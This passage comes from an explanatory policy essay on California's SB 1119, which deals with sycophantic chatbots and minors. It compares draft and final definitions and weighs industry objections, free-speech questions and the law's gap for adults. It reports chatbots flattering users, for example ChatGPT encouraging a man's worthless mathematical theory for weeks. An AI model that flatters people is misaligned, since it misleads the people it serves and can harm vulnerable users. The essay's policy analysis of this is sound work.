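Any rule against engagement-driven flattery has to still allow chatbots to be kind. Suppose a 15-year-old shows a chatbot a short story and says she thinks it is her best yet. The story is good, and the chatbot warmly tells her so and points out the two scenes that work best. She comes back the next day with another story.

Under SB 1119's June draft, this answer might count as sycophantic, because it validates something she wants and its main measurable effect may be that she returned. The draft made no exception for accurate answers. It would still not count as "excessively" sycophantic, because accurate praise doesn't undermine her judgement. Even so, a nervous developer might have preferred a less warm chatbot, the outcome Pulipaka and colleagues feared.

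The draft was also too narrow. If a chatbot falsely told a boy that he needn't revise for an exam, and he failed and never used it again, the answer would have harmed him without increasing engagement. The draft would not have counted that answer as sycophantic unless someone could prove that its purpose had been engagement.

The final text works well for the story, because praise for a good story is proportionate to the context whether or not it brings her back. But the new wording has a gap of its own, which shows when the answers vary. The last column of the table applies Li and colleagues' definition, which depends on whether agreeing made the answer less truthful.

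| Answer to the 15-year-old | June draft | Final text | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, accurate praise for a good story | Perhaps sycophantic, but not excessive | Allowed | Not sycophantic |
| Extravagant praise for a weak story | Covered if it mainly serves engagement and impairs her judgement | Covered | Sycophantic |
| Calm agreement that a quarrel was her friend's fault, when it was mostly hers | Covered on the same conditions | Not covered by the flattery clause | Sycophantic |

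The third answer contains no praise, so a clause about "praise or flattery" probably doesn't cover it. People in the University of Florida study were also slow to notice this kind of agreement. California's final text therefore leaves out much of the flattery that users and testers can't see, and mainly covers the kind they can already recognise.

The clause on emotional support raises a different difficulty. If the girl writes that she feels alone, "I'm glad you told me" seems safe, but "you can always talk to me" may encourage reliance, though a teenager with nobody else to talk to might benefit from hearing it. The law lets a chatbot give children information about abuse, bullying and similar dangers. The safest answer under the law is probably a kind one that also names a person she could speak to.

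None of the definitions in the table would have been easy to enforce. Under the June draft, a prosecutor would have needed the developer's own A/B tests and retention figures to prove that flattery served engagement. A case could therefore have brought out data that outsiders have never seen for HH, but a company could also have made itself harder to prosecute by not measuring the link between flattery and engagement.

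### Objections from industry

A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that "sycophantic" was pejorative and that its definition was subjective and hard to apply. It asked them to prohibit specific, identifiable conduct instead. American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the ban was too vague to comply with, would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. The committee's July analysis includes these objections and a reply that the test for excessive sycophancy borrowed the definition of dark patterns in California's existing privacy law, so companies already had to work with similar language.

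Legislators nevertheless did roughly what the coalition had asked. Applying "disproportionate to the context" still takes judgement, but a court can do it by reading the conversation, without finding out what the developer intended or how retention changed. The objection about vagueness was fair, but in addressing it legislators removed the law's link to engagement.

On free speech, the committee's staff argued that the government can restrict an AI that operates on its own until a court with authority rules otherwise. They relied on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as an AI's output becomes less closely tied to a human's expressive choice. Flattery learned from ratings fits this reasoning, because nobody at OpenAI chose to express the opinion that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. The staff acknowledged that the case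 is harder when a small group carefully shapes a model to express the group's own views. A developer could claim that it had shaped its chatbot's warm manner in this way, but it would then be harder to argue to a jury that the flattery was accidental.

The objections about cost also changed the bill. Startups complained about annual risk assessments and audits, and TechNet, a technology trade group, said that outside audits were expensive and exposed confidential information. In the final text:

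- Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit before 2032.
- Larger operators generally need one every two years.
- One risk assessment can cover a group of similar chatbots.
- Prosecutors and families can no longer seek punitive damages under the law.

TechNet's objection to fixed time limits is still partly persuasive. It pointed out that the rules apply to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork as well as to a child attached to a companion chatbot. Only a parent with a linked account can lift the two-hour limit. Without one, the student may have to stop in the middle of an essay, even though the chatbot's help was accurate and free of flattery.

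TechNet also argued that SB 243 was too new for anyone to know whether it worked. That was true, and it is also true of SB 1119, whose main duties have not begun. Supporters replied that children were already being hurt, which justified acting early but doesn't show that these measures will help.

OpenAI supported the final bill, which it said "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". The company also had commercial reasons to support it. Because the state law applies to its rivals too, OpenAI should lose fewer users by making ChatGPT less flattering for teenagers than it would if it acted alone. The law also barely affects its much larger adult business.

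### The gap for adults

Adults in California have the right to be told that a chatbot is an AI and to get a referral if they mention suicide. Knowing that a chatbot is an AI does little to protect them from flattery. Allan Brooks presumably knew that he was talking to ChatGPT during the weeks it encouraged his worthless mathematical theory. Flattery also swayed the adults in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, and the committee's own list of deaths included a 23-year-old.

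Oakland Privacy, a civil-liberties group, asked legislators to apply SB 1119 to all users. The final law lets an operator do so instead of determining ages, but the operator must then apply all the protections for children. Adults whose age it didn't know would also lose the chatbot's memory feature and be cut off after two hours. Most operators will probably find this unattractive and check ages instead, and Eichen and Leong expect them to rely largely on a signal from the user's phone or app store. An operator that excludes minors then has to do little more than publish a description of how it checks ages.

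One argument for treating adults differently is that they can knowingly choose a flattering chatbot, as they might choose a flattering friend. Another is that a state that decides how much praise adults may receive interferes a good deal in their conversations. But the first argument assumes that adults recognise the flattery, and people often don't. A sycophancy score on the label, which none of the twelve state laws requires, would interfere much less than a ban and would give adults information to help them choose.

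Adults might still benefit if developers train one model for everyone and penalise flattery in it to satisfy the rules for children. OpenAI has instead made ChatGPT for Teens a separate version. The better a company can separate its users by age, the less a law about children will affect the reward used to train the chatbot for everyone else.
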